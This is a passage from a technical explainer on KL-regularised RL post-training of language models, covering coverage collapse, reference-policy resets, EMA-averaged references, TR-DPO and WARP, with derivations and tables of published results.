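| Reward minus V | −0.73 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Change in logit | −0.146 | 0.119 | 0.027 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.203 | 0.062 | −0.030 |

The best response has the largest advantage, but the formula multiplies that advantage by a probability of only 0.1, so the best response's logit rises much less than the good response's. Because probabilities must add up to one, any response whose logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average, here 0.057, loses probability. The best response therefore becomes rarer, while expected reward rises at a rate of 0.036.

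This flaw arises on the path that gradient ascent takes to the optimum π*. The optimum itself does not have the flaw, because it favours the best response most.

Once the bad response has almost disappeared, the best response slowly starts to gain on the good one. If p and q are their probabilities, log(p/q) grows at a rate of 2 × 0.1 × p × q, where 0.1 is the difference between their rewards. With α = 1, the best response needs roughly 70 steps to catch up from a probability of 0.1, and about 5,000 from 0.001. The expected reward hardly changes during this time, so the run looks as if it has converged.

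This example needs at least three levels of reward. If every response earned 0 or 1, expected reward would equal the probability of a best response, so expected reward could not rise while that probability fell. For a single prompt with exact gradients and no penalty, coverage collapse is therefore impossible with a right-or-wrong reward but possible with partial credit. ProRL gave partial credit for code, but coverage collapse would not explain the fall on Codeforces, because expected reward keeps rising during coverage collapse.

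### The lower bound

Huang and colleagues prove how long the delay can be by constructing a difficult case. Let ε be the allowed shortfall from the maximum reward, with ε at most 1/64. The base model, which is also the reference, has the following responses to a single prompt:

- The best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6.
- A near-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a probability of 1/3.
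- About 1/ε bad responses have a reward of 0 and share the remaining half of the probability.

The base model's coverage is 6, so six samples are enough on average to see the best response. Training uses REINFORCE, which is plain gradient ascent on J, with exact gradients, a learning rate of at most 1/5 and any value of β, including zero. If the policy is to come within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, its coverage must first worsen to more than e^(1/(4√ε))/7. The number of steps is at least

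e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630α√ε).

The delay therefore grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Without a penalty, the bound is larger and grows exponentially in 1/ε. The table gives both at the highest permitted learning rate, α = 0.2.

| Allowed shortfall ε | Minimum steps with a penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 57 billion | about 10²⁷⁰ |

The bound is too weak to be useful at ε = 0.01 and very large at 0.0001. The large bound is less alarming than it looks because the construction ties the near-best response's reward to ε. A learner that always gives the near-best response falls short of the best by only 3ε, so the 57 billion steps in the last row are needed to close a gap of only 0.0003. Coverage collapse lowers reward more when the near-best response is clearly worse than the best, but recovery is then also faster.

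Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a milder case, in which the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 and the best response starts at a probability of 1/16. Collapse slowed training here but did not stop it. With a fixed reference and a learning rate of 1, expected reward took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps, with a penalty about 30 times stronger, cut this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520.

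### Why the penalty pulls back too late

The base model produces the best response one time in six, so a strong enough penalty toward that model would protect the response. However, a penalty that strong also prevents the learner from reaching the target.

In the constructed case, a policy comes within ε of the maximum only if the best response is at least twice as likely as the near-best one. The base model makes the best response half as likely as the near-best one. The optimum π* multiplies these odds by exp(3ε/β). Raising them from 1/2 to at least 2 requires a factor of at least 4, so β can be at most about 2.2ε.

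At ε = 0.001 this makes β about 0.0022. If the best response then becomes ten times rarer than under the base model, the penalty adds only 0.005 to its effective reward. The reward differences between the bad responses and the others, which drive the collapse, are close to 1. The penalty adds more as the best response becomes rarer, but the gradient multiplies this correction by the response's probability, which is by then tiny.

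Resets avoid this trade-off because each stage can use a strong penalty without permanently holding the learner near the base model. Huang and colleagues also prove a matching positive result, which the section on convergence proofs covers.

Huang and colleagues prove their lower bound for a policy with a separate logit for each response. A language model's responses share weights, and PPO and GRPO add clipping and sampling noise. They expect coverage collapse to persist in these harder conditions but don't prove it. The choice of optimiser may matter too. Adam and its variants divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. With one logit per response, this would raise the logits of the best and near-best responses at similar rates and remove much of the imbalance. It is unclear how much of this effect remains when responses share weights.

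### Evidence from real models

Several experiments show trained language models losing access to good responses, though none reproduces the constructed case. The closest is *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), which uses arithmetic problems with several valid solutions. It compares the probability a model assigned to 1,530 valid continuations at steps 25 and 275 of PPO training. The change in log-probability was 11 times larger before the first arithmetic operation than during the rest of the solution, where it was 0.71 nats. The model largely no longer began these solutions but could still carry them out. Inserting a short opening into its own failed attempts produced a valid solution 17.6% of the time.

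*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) finds a similar narrowing in the language model Qwen2.5-3B. In 14 of 15 comparisons, training with a verifiable reward reduced the number of distinct ways the model solved problems. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

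This loss of variety among correct answers differs from coverage collapse because any correct answer earns the full reward, but the arithmetic is closely related. If a common correct response has a probability of 0.60, a rare correct one 0.01 and a wrong one 0.39, an exact gradient step lowers the log-probability of the rare correct response by 0.044α. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that this narrowing comes from maximising expected reward itself, not just from poor tuning.

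Narrowing can also weaken later learning. GRPO learns from groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses, and a model that repeats one answer produces fewer of these mixed groups. In the Qwen2.5-3B experiments, a method that used replay increased the share of mixed groups and reversed the narrowing. The method still helped when training included a KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty alone had not solved the problem.

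Training on many prompts with a right-or-wrong reward can reduce coverage, although training on a single prompt with exact gradients cannot. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training brings a model closer to certain success on some problems but makes others harder for it to solve. For example, suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, and after training it solves them 90% and 0.5% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from almost 100% to 64%. This would explain why the advantage of trained models shrinks when they get many attempts.

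Low coverage can stop learning, whatever caused it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models earned a reward only for producing a particular quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with a probability of about 3.5%, learned to produce it after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned to. In groups of 16, a response with a probability of 3.5% appears in 43% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.5% appears in only 8%. The models also differ in size and training, so starting probability may not be the only reason for the different results.

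A model can still be learning while its reward curve is flat. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 30-billion-parameter model that stayed at 1.2% accuracy on mathematics problems and then reached 29.7% by step 20. Verma recommends checking whether rewards still vary within each group. If they do, the model is still receiving a signal, and it may be too early to reset the reference or stop the run.

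## Replacing the reference at intervals

A reference reset overwrites the reference policy with a copy of the current learner. From then on, the KL penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original one. Training with resets works like this:

1. Start with the supervised model as both learner and reference. Choose β and an interval of R updates.
2. Train the learner as usual, with a penalty of β times its KL from the current reference.
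3. After R updates, copy the learner's weights into the reference.
4. Keep or clear the optimiser's state, and go back to step 2.

Some teams use a rule instead of a fixed interval, such as resetting when validation scores stop rising.

A reset leaves the learner's responses unchanged but changes the next update. The KL and the penalty's gradient both return to zero, while β keeps its value. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, learning stopped once reward minus penalty was 0.37 for every response. A reset at that point removes the penalty, so reward minus penalty goes back to 0, 1 and 2. Response C is then 1.17 above the learner's average of 0.83 and starts gaining probability again.

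The penalty returns to zero each time the reference is replaced, so a very short interval makes it useless. If the reference is replaced after every update (R = 1), the learner and the reference are identical whenever the algorithm computes a gradient, and the penalty has no effect at any β.

*Scaling Up RL* clears the optimiser's state at each reset, while ProRL v2 keeps it. Adam, a common optimiser, stores a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. With its usual settings, half the weight in the first average comes from the last 7 updates or so, and half the weight in the second comes from the last 690. If the team keeps the state, the old penalty's gradient still influences the first average for a few updates after the reset. If the team clears it, Adam's first update moves every parameter by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Neither effect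 looks large over an interval of hundreds of updates.

### Several strong rounds equal one weak round

Suppose training solves each round exactly. After the first round, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). This policy becomes the new reference, so the second round multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(β/k)).

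So k rounds at strength β end at the same policy as a single round at β/k from the original reference.

In the three-response example, one round at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.739, 0.201 and 0.0606. The second round multiplies these by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 again, giving 0.739, 0.546 and 0.448. Dividing by their sum, 1.733, gives probabilities of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, the same as the optimum for a single round at β = 0.5. The table continues to four rounds.

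| Round at β = 1 | Equivalent single β | Probability of C | Expected reward | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.598 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 0.15 | 3.67 |

As the number of rounds k grows, β/k approaches zero, so the penalty for moving away from the original model vanishes in the limit. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) likewise notes that its own method, which replaces the reference every round, in effect maximises the reward without a penalty.

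Two responses with equal rewards still have the same relative probabilities as in the original model, because each round multiplies both by the same factor. In theory, then, resets preserve the variety among equally good answers. But if a round ends with some of that variety missing, the next reference lacks it too, and no later penalty pushes the learner to recover it.

The formula for k rounds also assumes that the reward stays the same. If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the result is

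π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp([r₁(y) + … + r_k(y)]/β).

Every reward model so far counts equally, as if the team had averaged the scores of all k models and used a penalty of β/k. Independent errors partly cancel, but a mistake in the first reward model continues to affect the policy until later ones correct it. With a fixed reference, only the latest reward model affects the optimum.

The equivalence also depends on the direction of the KL. It is only approximate with k3 in the loss, because k3's gradient is that of the forward KL. Two rounds at β = 1 then put 77% of the probability on C, while one round at β = 0.5 puts 73% there.

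### Summarisation with a gold reward model

If resets only weakened the penalty, a smaller β would have the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family as the gold model. They sampled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from each supervised model, labelled them with the gold model and trained a proxy reward model on the labels. They then trained the learner with GRPO, making one update per batch and resetting the reference every 200 updates.

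The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the human-written one.

| Model | Supervised | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resetting the reference raised scores by 8 to 16 points on three models but did not improve the fourth, which already scored highest with a fixed reference. With resets, the smaller Pythia model scored slightly higher than the larger one, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

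The comparison was reasonably fair to the fixed penalty. For the Pythia models, Ackermann and colleagues tried β from 0.03 to 0.10 for the fixed penalty and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Seven full rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to a single β of about 0.04, which is within the range they tried for the fixed penalty.

On Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should end at the same policy as a fixed β of 0.06. At update 1,200, around when the two should match, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

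They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third, and so on. If every stage reaches its optimum, this schedule and the resets have the same target throughout. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. They put the penalty in the loss, where the standard estimator gives a forward-KL gradient, so the targets were probably not identical. But the proxy rewards were similar, so this is unlikely to explain the gap. The result seems to depend on how training reaches the target, as well as on the target itself.

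### The flat-optimum explanation

The explanations from the previous section don't fit this result well. If resets help because the penalty had cancelled the reward, or because the best response had become too rare, then resets should raise the proxy reward, which is what training maximises. Neither explanation predicts a higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward.

Ackermann and colleagues propose that resetting the reference leads the learner to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient spiked after each reset, while the reward climbed quickly, and shrank once the reward levelled off. To measure sharpness, they perturbed the weights in 32 random directions and recorded the largest drop in reward. Sharpness fell along with the gradient, and so did the reward model's error on the learner's current summaries, so the next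 round started with a reward model that was more accurate on the responses it had to score.

Their theory connects sharpness to error through pairs of similar responses. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most m, but the proxy scores them more than K apart, with K greater than m. The proxy must then be wrong about that pair. If such pairs make up a share P of the pairs that the learner produces, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

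2 · (σ(K) − σ(m))² · P.

With K = 3, m = 0.1 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.037.

Showing that flat weights lead to few such pairs takes more assumptions. The proof assumes the Gaussian policy mentioned earlier, a proxy reward that varies smoothly, and a true reward that changes gradually with the distance between responses. It isn't obvious how to measure that distance for text. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the assumption about the true reward fails under most natural measures.

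The shrinking gradient is weak evidence on its own, since gradients generally shrink as training approaches an optimum. The falling proxy error is more convincing. But Ackermann and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for why resets beat the β schedule: the new reference holds the learner near a good region found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty toward the original model does not. This explanation doesn't require flatness, and the experiments don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

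### How long a round should last

If the flat-optimum account is right, long rounds should work better, because the gradient falls substantially only after the reward has levelled off. In Pythia 1B runs of 1,500 updates, longer intervals gave a better gold reward for a given KL. Ackermann and colleagues chose an interval of 200 because 400 took too much compute. Part of the benefit of longer intervals may come from having fewer resets in the same number of updates, which leaves a stronger anchor.

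The exact-gradient simulation by Huang and colleagues in the previous section showed the opposite pattern. Resetting the reference every 10 steps reached the target much sooner than resetting it every 100. The reward was exact, so waiting after it levelled off gained nothing. Huang and colleagues still warn against leaving rounds badly unfinished, because errors accumulate from one reference to the next. They note that one to four gradient steps per round are common in practice, and suggest tuning the number of steps, the clipping band and the batch size together with β. It seems reasonable, then, for rounds to last longer when the reward model is less reliable.

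### AlpacaFarm

The benefit did not carry over clearly to general instructions. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 nano provided the preferences and judged the final responses. They tuned each method's strength and used early stopping. The table shows win rates against the dataset's reference responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
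| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets and the fixed penalty scored within a point of each other on the two smaller models, and resets were 3.6 points behind on the largest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline twice more, including the supervised and reward models. In the three runs, the fixed penalty scored 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 (average 30.4), and resets scored 22.3, 27.1 and 42.4 (average 30.6).

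Short runs may have put resets at a disadvantage. The 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter runs lasted at most 500 updates, enough for only two resets at the usual interval, and early stopping could end a run sooner.

Resets beat the fixed penalty only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. This is harder to reconcile with the flat-optimum explanation, because if resets helped mainly by keeping training where the reward model is accurate, they should help most when the reward model is weak. The result fits better with the explanation that resets weaken the anchor to the original model, since drifting further from that model does less harm when the score is reliable.

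### Published recipes

Resets predate these experiments, and developers have used them for several reasons. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, describes an iterative version of the method that resets the reference each time it retrains the reward model. As training goes on, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the policy, so the method trains the reward model further on the policy's latest responses, with 10% of the earlier data mixed in. The current policy then becomes the reference for the next round.

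*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes an experiment that trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone. The team replaced the reference every 400 updates because the policy moves far from its starting point over thousands of updates. The sampling policy changed much more often, since each round of generation produced 8,192 responses, enough for 16 updates. Each reference therefore stayed in place for 25 rounds, or about 205,000 responses.

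*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a newer run that trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward came partly from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The run reset the reference every 192 updates but lasted only 360, so there was just one reset. The full system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained policy hallucinating less by default, so the result is little help in judging resets.

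| Source | When the reference changes | β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | When the team retrains the reward model | 0.04 | The old reward model may not supervise the current policy well |
| *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* | Every round of preference training | 0.1 | To optimise the reward without the penalty |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Every 400 updates | 0.001 | The policy moves far from the initial reference |
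| *Scaling Up RL* | Mostly when progress stalls or scores fall | 0.0001 | The KL term can dominate the loss |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summarisation | Every 200 updates | 0.2 to 0.4 | To find flatter regions with a more accurate reward |
| Prasad and colleagues | Every 192 updates | 0.02 | |

The values of β differ by a factor of up to 4,000, but they can't be used to rank how tightly each method constrains the learner, because reward scales, KL estimators and loss functions also differ.

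Resets have different effects at the two ends of this range. At β = 0.3, fully optimizing one round moves the learner only part of the way toward the highest-scoring responses, and further rounds move it closer. At β = 0.001, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimum of a single round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. That leaves almost no wrong answers, so another round hardly changes the optimum. However, small changes across thousands of tokens, unrelated to correctness, can still add up to a penalty as large as the reward. A reset removes that penalty, which fits the reason given in *DeepSeek-R1*.

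Kimi K1.5 and K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, build the reset into the loss. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method has no separate KL penalty. It trains the learner so that, for each sampled response,

β · log[π(y)/π_t(y)] ≈ r(y) − average reward for the prompt,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. The formula for π* gives almost the same equation, with β log Z in place of the average reward. In the three-response example at β = 1, β log Z is 0.20 and the average reward under the reference is 0.11. The two get closer as β rises. Since π_t changes every round, so does the reference. Huang and colleagues also place some versions of two 2026 methods, OAPL and KARL, in this family. The related methods A*-PO and SPO keep a fixed reference.

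*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* compares a fixed reference with one updated every round, over several rounds of DPO-style training on mathematics. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. Updating the reference every round gave a much better final model. A β of 0.1 worked better than 0.01 or 0.5, and at 0.5 each round improved the model less. So β evidently still matters with a moving reference, even though the long-run target is the unpenalised reward.

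### What the KL reading no longer shows

Once the reference is reset, the KL on a training dashboard measures how far the learner has moved since the reset, not how far it has moved from the original model. Verma warns about this change in meaning and says that refreshing the reference also weakens the anchor to the original model. Verma advises keeping the base model as the reference and controlling drift with a stronger penalty or earlier stopping.

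In the four-round table, the reading never goes above 0.30 nats, but the learner ends 3.67 nats from the original. Even added up across the four rounds, the readings come to only 0.86 nats.

The gap grows quickly when rewards are normally distributed under the original model. Each solved round then ends at the same KL from its own reference, σ²/(2β²), but after k rounds the KL from the original model is k² times as large. If every round ends at 1 nat, the learner is 25 nats from the original after five rounds and 100 after ten. In the made-up overoptimisation example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaked at 20 nats, so the learner would be past the peak by the end of the fifth round, when its KL from the current reference would still be 1 nat.

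A controller that adjusts β to hit a target KL can make the problem worse. Each reset of the reference returns the measured KL to zero, and the controller then lowers β until the KL reaches the target again. A target of 8 nats therefore limits each round rather than the whole run.

Measuring the KL from the original model on an occasional sample of responses avoids the confusion without putting that distance back into the objective. Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold reward against this distance. In their summarisation experiments on Pythia 1B, resets reached higher gold rewards than any strength of fixed penalty they tried, which also counts against Verma's advice as a general rule. On AlpacaFarm, the simpler fixed penalty was about as good as resets on the smaller models and better on the largest. For a new task with a learned reward model, a fixed reference seems the safer starting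 point, and resets are worth trying if a separate measure of quality is available to check them.

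## Averaged reference policies

A reset moves the reference all at once and then leaves it alone, often for hundreds of updates. An averaged reference moves a little at a time. After each update, the training software mixes a small share of the learner's weights into the reference:

new reference = ρ · old reference + (1 − ρ) · learner.

This is an exponential moving average, or EMA. At ρ = 1 the reference never changes, and at ρ = 0 every update replaces it with a copy of the learner. At ρ = 0.99, half of the original model's contribution remains after 69 updates and less than 1% after 460. The average takes no extra memory because training with a KL penalty already requires storing a reference.

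The formula averages weights, not probabilities. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting model can usually be averaged this way without harm, although averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a broken one. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) rely on this empirical regularity throughout *WARP*.

The idea comes from Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the long-term reward of each action. The training target for one situation includes the network's own prediction for the next situation, so every update also shifts the target. An older copy of the network, called the target network, supplies steadier predictions. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes hard updates, which copy the network at intervals, from soft updates, which gradually average the network into the copy, and describes both as a balance between stability and recency. The parallel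 with RLHF is loose, because Q-learning moves the network towards the target network's values, whereas in RLHF the reward moves the learner away from the reference and the penalty only limits how far it goes.

### The lag equation

Zhang and Ba calculate how far such a reference lags behind the policy for all weights at once, but a single direction is enough to show the mechanism.

Let the lag be the learner's position minus the reference's, and let g be the reward gradient. The derivation approximates the KL between nearby policies as ½ · f · lag², where f, the Fisher curvature, measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in that direction. It also treats f and g as constant for a while.

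1. The penalty's gradient is β · f · lag, so one update moves the learner by α(g − βf · lag).
2. Meanwhile the reference covers a share 1 − ρ of the distance to where the learner was, which leaves ρ · lag.
3. Adding the two gives

next lag = (ρ − αβf) · lag + αg.

The lag stops changing when it reaches

steady lag = αg/(1 − ρ + αβf).

At that lag, the learner still moves by αg · (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + αβf) per update. Without a penalty it would move by αg. The table uses αβf = 0.01.

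| ρ | Steady lag | Learner's speed, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9αg | 91% |
| 0.99 | 50αg | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91αg | 9% |
| 1 | 100αg | 0 |

With a fixed reference, the lag grows until the penalty cancels the reward gradient, and the learner stops. With an averaged reference at ρ = 0.99, the lag settles at half that distance, where the penalty cancels only half the gradient. From then on, the learner and reference move at the same speed. The KL between them levels off at a quarter of its value with a fixed reference, so a flat KL curve doesn't mean the learner has stopped.

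An averaged reference slows the policy more in directions with higher curvature, where changes affect the model's output most. At ρ = 0.99, a direction with ten times the curvature keeps 9% of its speed, while one with a tenth of the curvature keeps 91%.

The equation also gives a stability condition. Each update multiplies the existing lag by ρ − αβf, so a disturbance dies out only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. It can never exceed 1, so the lag is stable as long as αβf stays below 1 + ρ. When αβf is between ρ and 1 + ρ, the multiplier is negative, and the lag swings from one side of its steady value to the other as it settles. At ρ = 0.99 and αβf = 1.5, each swing is about half the size of the last. At αβf = 2.1, each swing is 11% larger, and training diverges. The direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first, so it sets the limit for the whole model. Zhang and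 Ba note that the average squared length of the gradient of log π is an upper bound on that curvature.

With their settings, α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, f would have to reach about two billion to break the condition. But that figure applies to plain gradient ascent, and they trained with Adam, which rescales every gradient, so it is a poor guide to the real margin. The assumption of a constant reward gradient is also strong, since that gradient usually shrinks as the policy improves. The equation seems more useful for understanding what ρ does than for choosing its value.

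### Slower drift, but no limit

The lag equation describes small steps. A different calculation, which assumes that training solves each step exactly, shows where the reference ends up over a long run.

Take a softmax-linear policy, in which the logits are a linear function of the weights, and suppose that it can represent the reward. Averaging weights then averages logits. Every policy in the sequence has the form

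π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(c · r(y)),

where π₀ is the original model and c, the tilt, is the strength with which the policy favours reward. If the reference has tilt c, the exact solution has tilt c + 1/β. Mixing the two gives a new reference with tilt

ρ · c + (1 − ρ)(c + 1/β) = c + (1 − ρ)/β.

So each update of the reference adds (1 − ρ)/β. Starting from zero, t updates bring the learner to a tilt of

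(1 + (1 − ρ)t)/β.

At ρ = 1, this is the optimum for a fixed reference. At ρ = 0, it reduces to the rule for resets, where each round adds another 1/β. For values in between, averaging has the same long-run effect as a reset every 1/(1 − ρ) updates, or every 100 updates at ρ = 0.99. In the three-response example at β = 1, averaging with ρ = 0.99 takes 300 updates to reach the policy that three resets produced, which gives response C a probability of 84%.

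The tilt keeps growing with t for any ρ below 1, so averaging slows the drift from the original model but does not bound it. If rewards are normally distributed under the original model, the KL from that model grows with the square of the tilt. At ρ = 0.99, a learner that starts 1 nat from the original model is then 4 nats away after 100 updates and 121 after 1,000, while its KL from the averaged reference stays at 1 nat.

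Real training takes many updates to approach each solution, so the policy drifts more slowly than the formula gives. The formula is still a reason to be careful with an averaged reference when the reward comes from a learned model. A team that wants a firm limit on drift has to set it another way, such as by fixing the number of updates or using a separate measure of quality.

### TR-DPO: moving the reference under a fixed dataset

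Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied both kinds of moving reference to DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling from the learner. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, DPO computes a margin

m = β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)]

and minimises −log σ(m). Their method, TR-DPO (trust-region DPO), either averages the learner into the reference after every update or resets the reference every τ updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a combination of the two, in which the software mixes in a share of the learner only every so many updates.

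During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response usually both fall, and the lost probability goes to responses that the data doesn't cover. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in this phase because the loss flattens out. The main part of the loss's curvature is proportional to σ(−m) · (1 − σ(−m)), where m is the margin. This product falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Setting the reference equal to the learner brings the margin back to 0 and restores the curvature.

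I would not put much weight on this argument.

The factor σ(−m) also scales the gradient, so a flat loss is partly a sign that DPO has already separated the two responses. Moving the reference makes DPO push them apart again, and it isn't clear why the second push should raise the probability of the preferred response when the first lowered it for both. A toy experiment gives the idea some support. In a small artificial decision problem with 100 random seeds, DPO shifted probability onto sequences outside the data, and both forms of TR-DPO reduced this shift.

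Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried moving references with IPO and KTO, two relatives of DPO. IPO has a squared loss, which is smallest when the gap between the two log ratios equals 1/(2β). Part of the curvature of a squared loss never fades, so the argument about fading curvature fits IPO less well. A simpler possible explanation for IPO is that a fixed reference limits the gap, and moving the reference removes that limit.

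The largest gains came from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The base model learned from comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset. The instruct model generated eight responses to each prompt in that dataset and learned from comparisons between the best and the worst, which a ranking model called PairRM picked. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for response length.

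| Starting model | Method | Fixed reference | Averaged, ρ = 0.2 | Reset every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by GPT-4, averaging raised DPO's score from 15.9 to 21.3 on the base model. On the instruct model, the score rose only from 32.6 to 34.7, a gain within the margin of error. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences in training may explain some of the gap.

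Results with Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters were less favourable to averaging. GPT-4 compared 500 responses from each moving-reference model with those of its fixed-reference counterpart, on both dialogue and summarisation. Three sizes, three methods and two tasks gave 18 comparisons for each type of update. Resetting every 512 updates won more often than it lost in 15 of them, while averaging with ρ = 0.4 did so in only 10. At 6.9 billion parameters, averaged TR-DPO lost to plain DPO on both tasks. It won 35.0% and lost 40.6% of the time on dialogue, and won 40.0% and lost 47.8% on summarisation, and the rest were ties.

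At values of ρ as low as 0.4 or 0.2, the reference trails the learner by roughly one update or less, so the margin stays near zero and DPO keeps pushing every pair apart at nearly full strength. The reference barely anchors the learner, and the learning rate and the length of the run limit the drift instead. With resets every 512 updates, by contrast, training is ordinary DPO for long stretches. Both settings beat plain DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which is hard to explain with a single mechanism.

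Part of the benefit could come from a weaker penalty. To check, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β on the 2.8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. At a low KL from the original model, models trained with fixed and moving references scored about the same. At a higher KL, those trained with moving references scored better, and their best scores were higher than any achieved with a fixed reference.

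In later summarisation experiments with a gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues found almost no gain from the reset form of TR-DPO over DPO.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 |

On three of these four models, resets had raised GRPO's score by 8 to 16 points. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO benefits less from resets because it has no reward model, and so no sharp reward peaks to avoid by moving to flatter regions. They did not test averaging, but *TUR-DPO* (2026), which describes a variant of DPO, compared a fixed reference with an averaged one at ρ = 0.995. Averaging gained 0.4 points on both GSM8K and open-ended questions, and slightly improved the calibration of the model's confidence. The large Llama 3 gains may therefore depend heavily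 on that set-up.

### WARP: averaging during and after training

WARP, from Google DeepMind, uses an averaged reference in reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, and then averages weights twice more. One iteration works as follows.

1. Train two or more policies separately from the same starting model, each with a KL penalty towards its own averaged reference. Only the order of the prompts differs between them.
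2. Merge the policies by spherical interpolation, layer by layer. The changes that two runs make to the weights are nearly at right angles, so a plain average would shrink the combined change to 71% of its length. Spherical interpolation keeps the full length.
3. Move the merged model back towards the starting model, keeping 30% of the change.
4. Use the result as the starting model for the next iteration.

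Step 3 adds some of the restraint that averaging lacks. If the KL grows with the square of the distance, as in the lag equation, keeping 30% of the change keeps only 9% of the KL. The reward falls proportionally less, so the interpolated models had a higher reward at a given KL than the policies had during training. But each iteration pulls the model back only towards that iteration's starting model, so drift can still build up across iterations.

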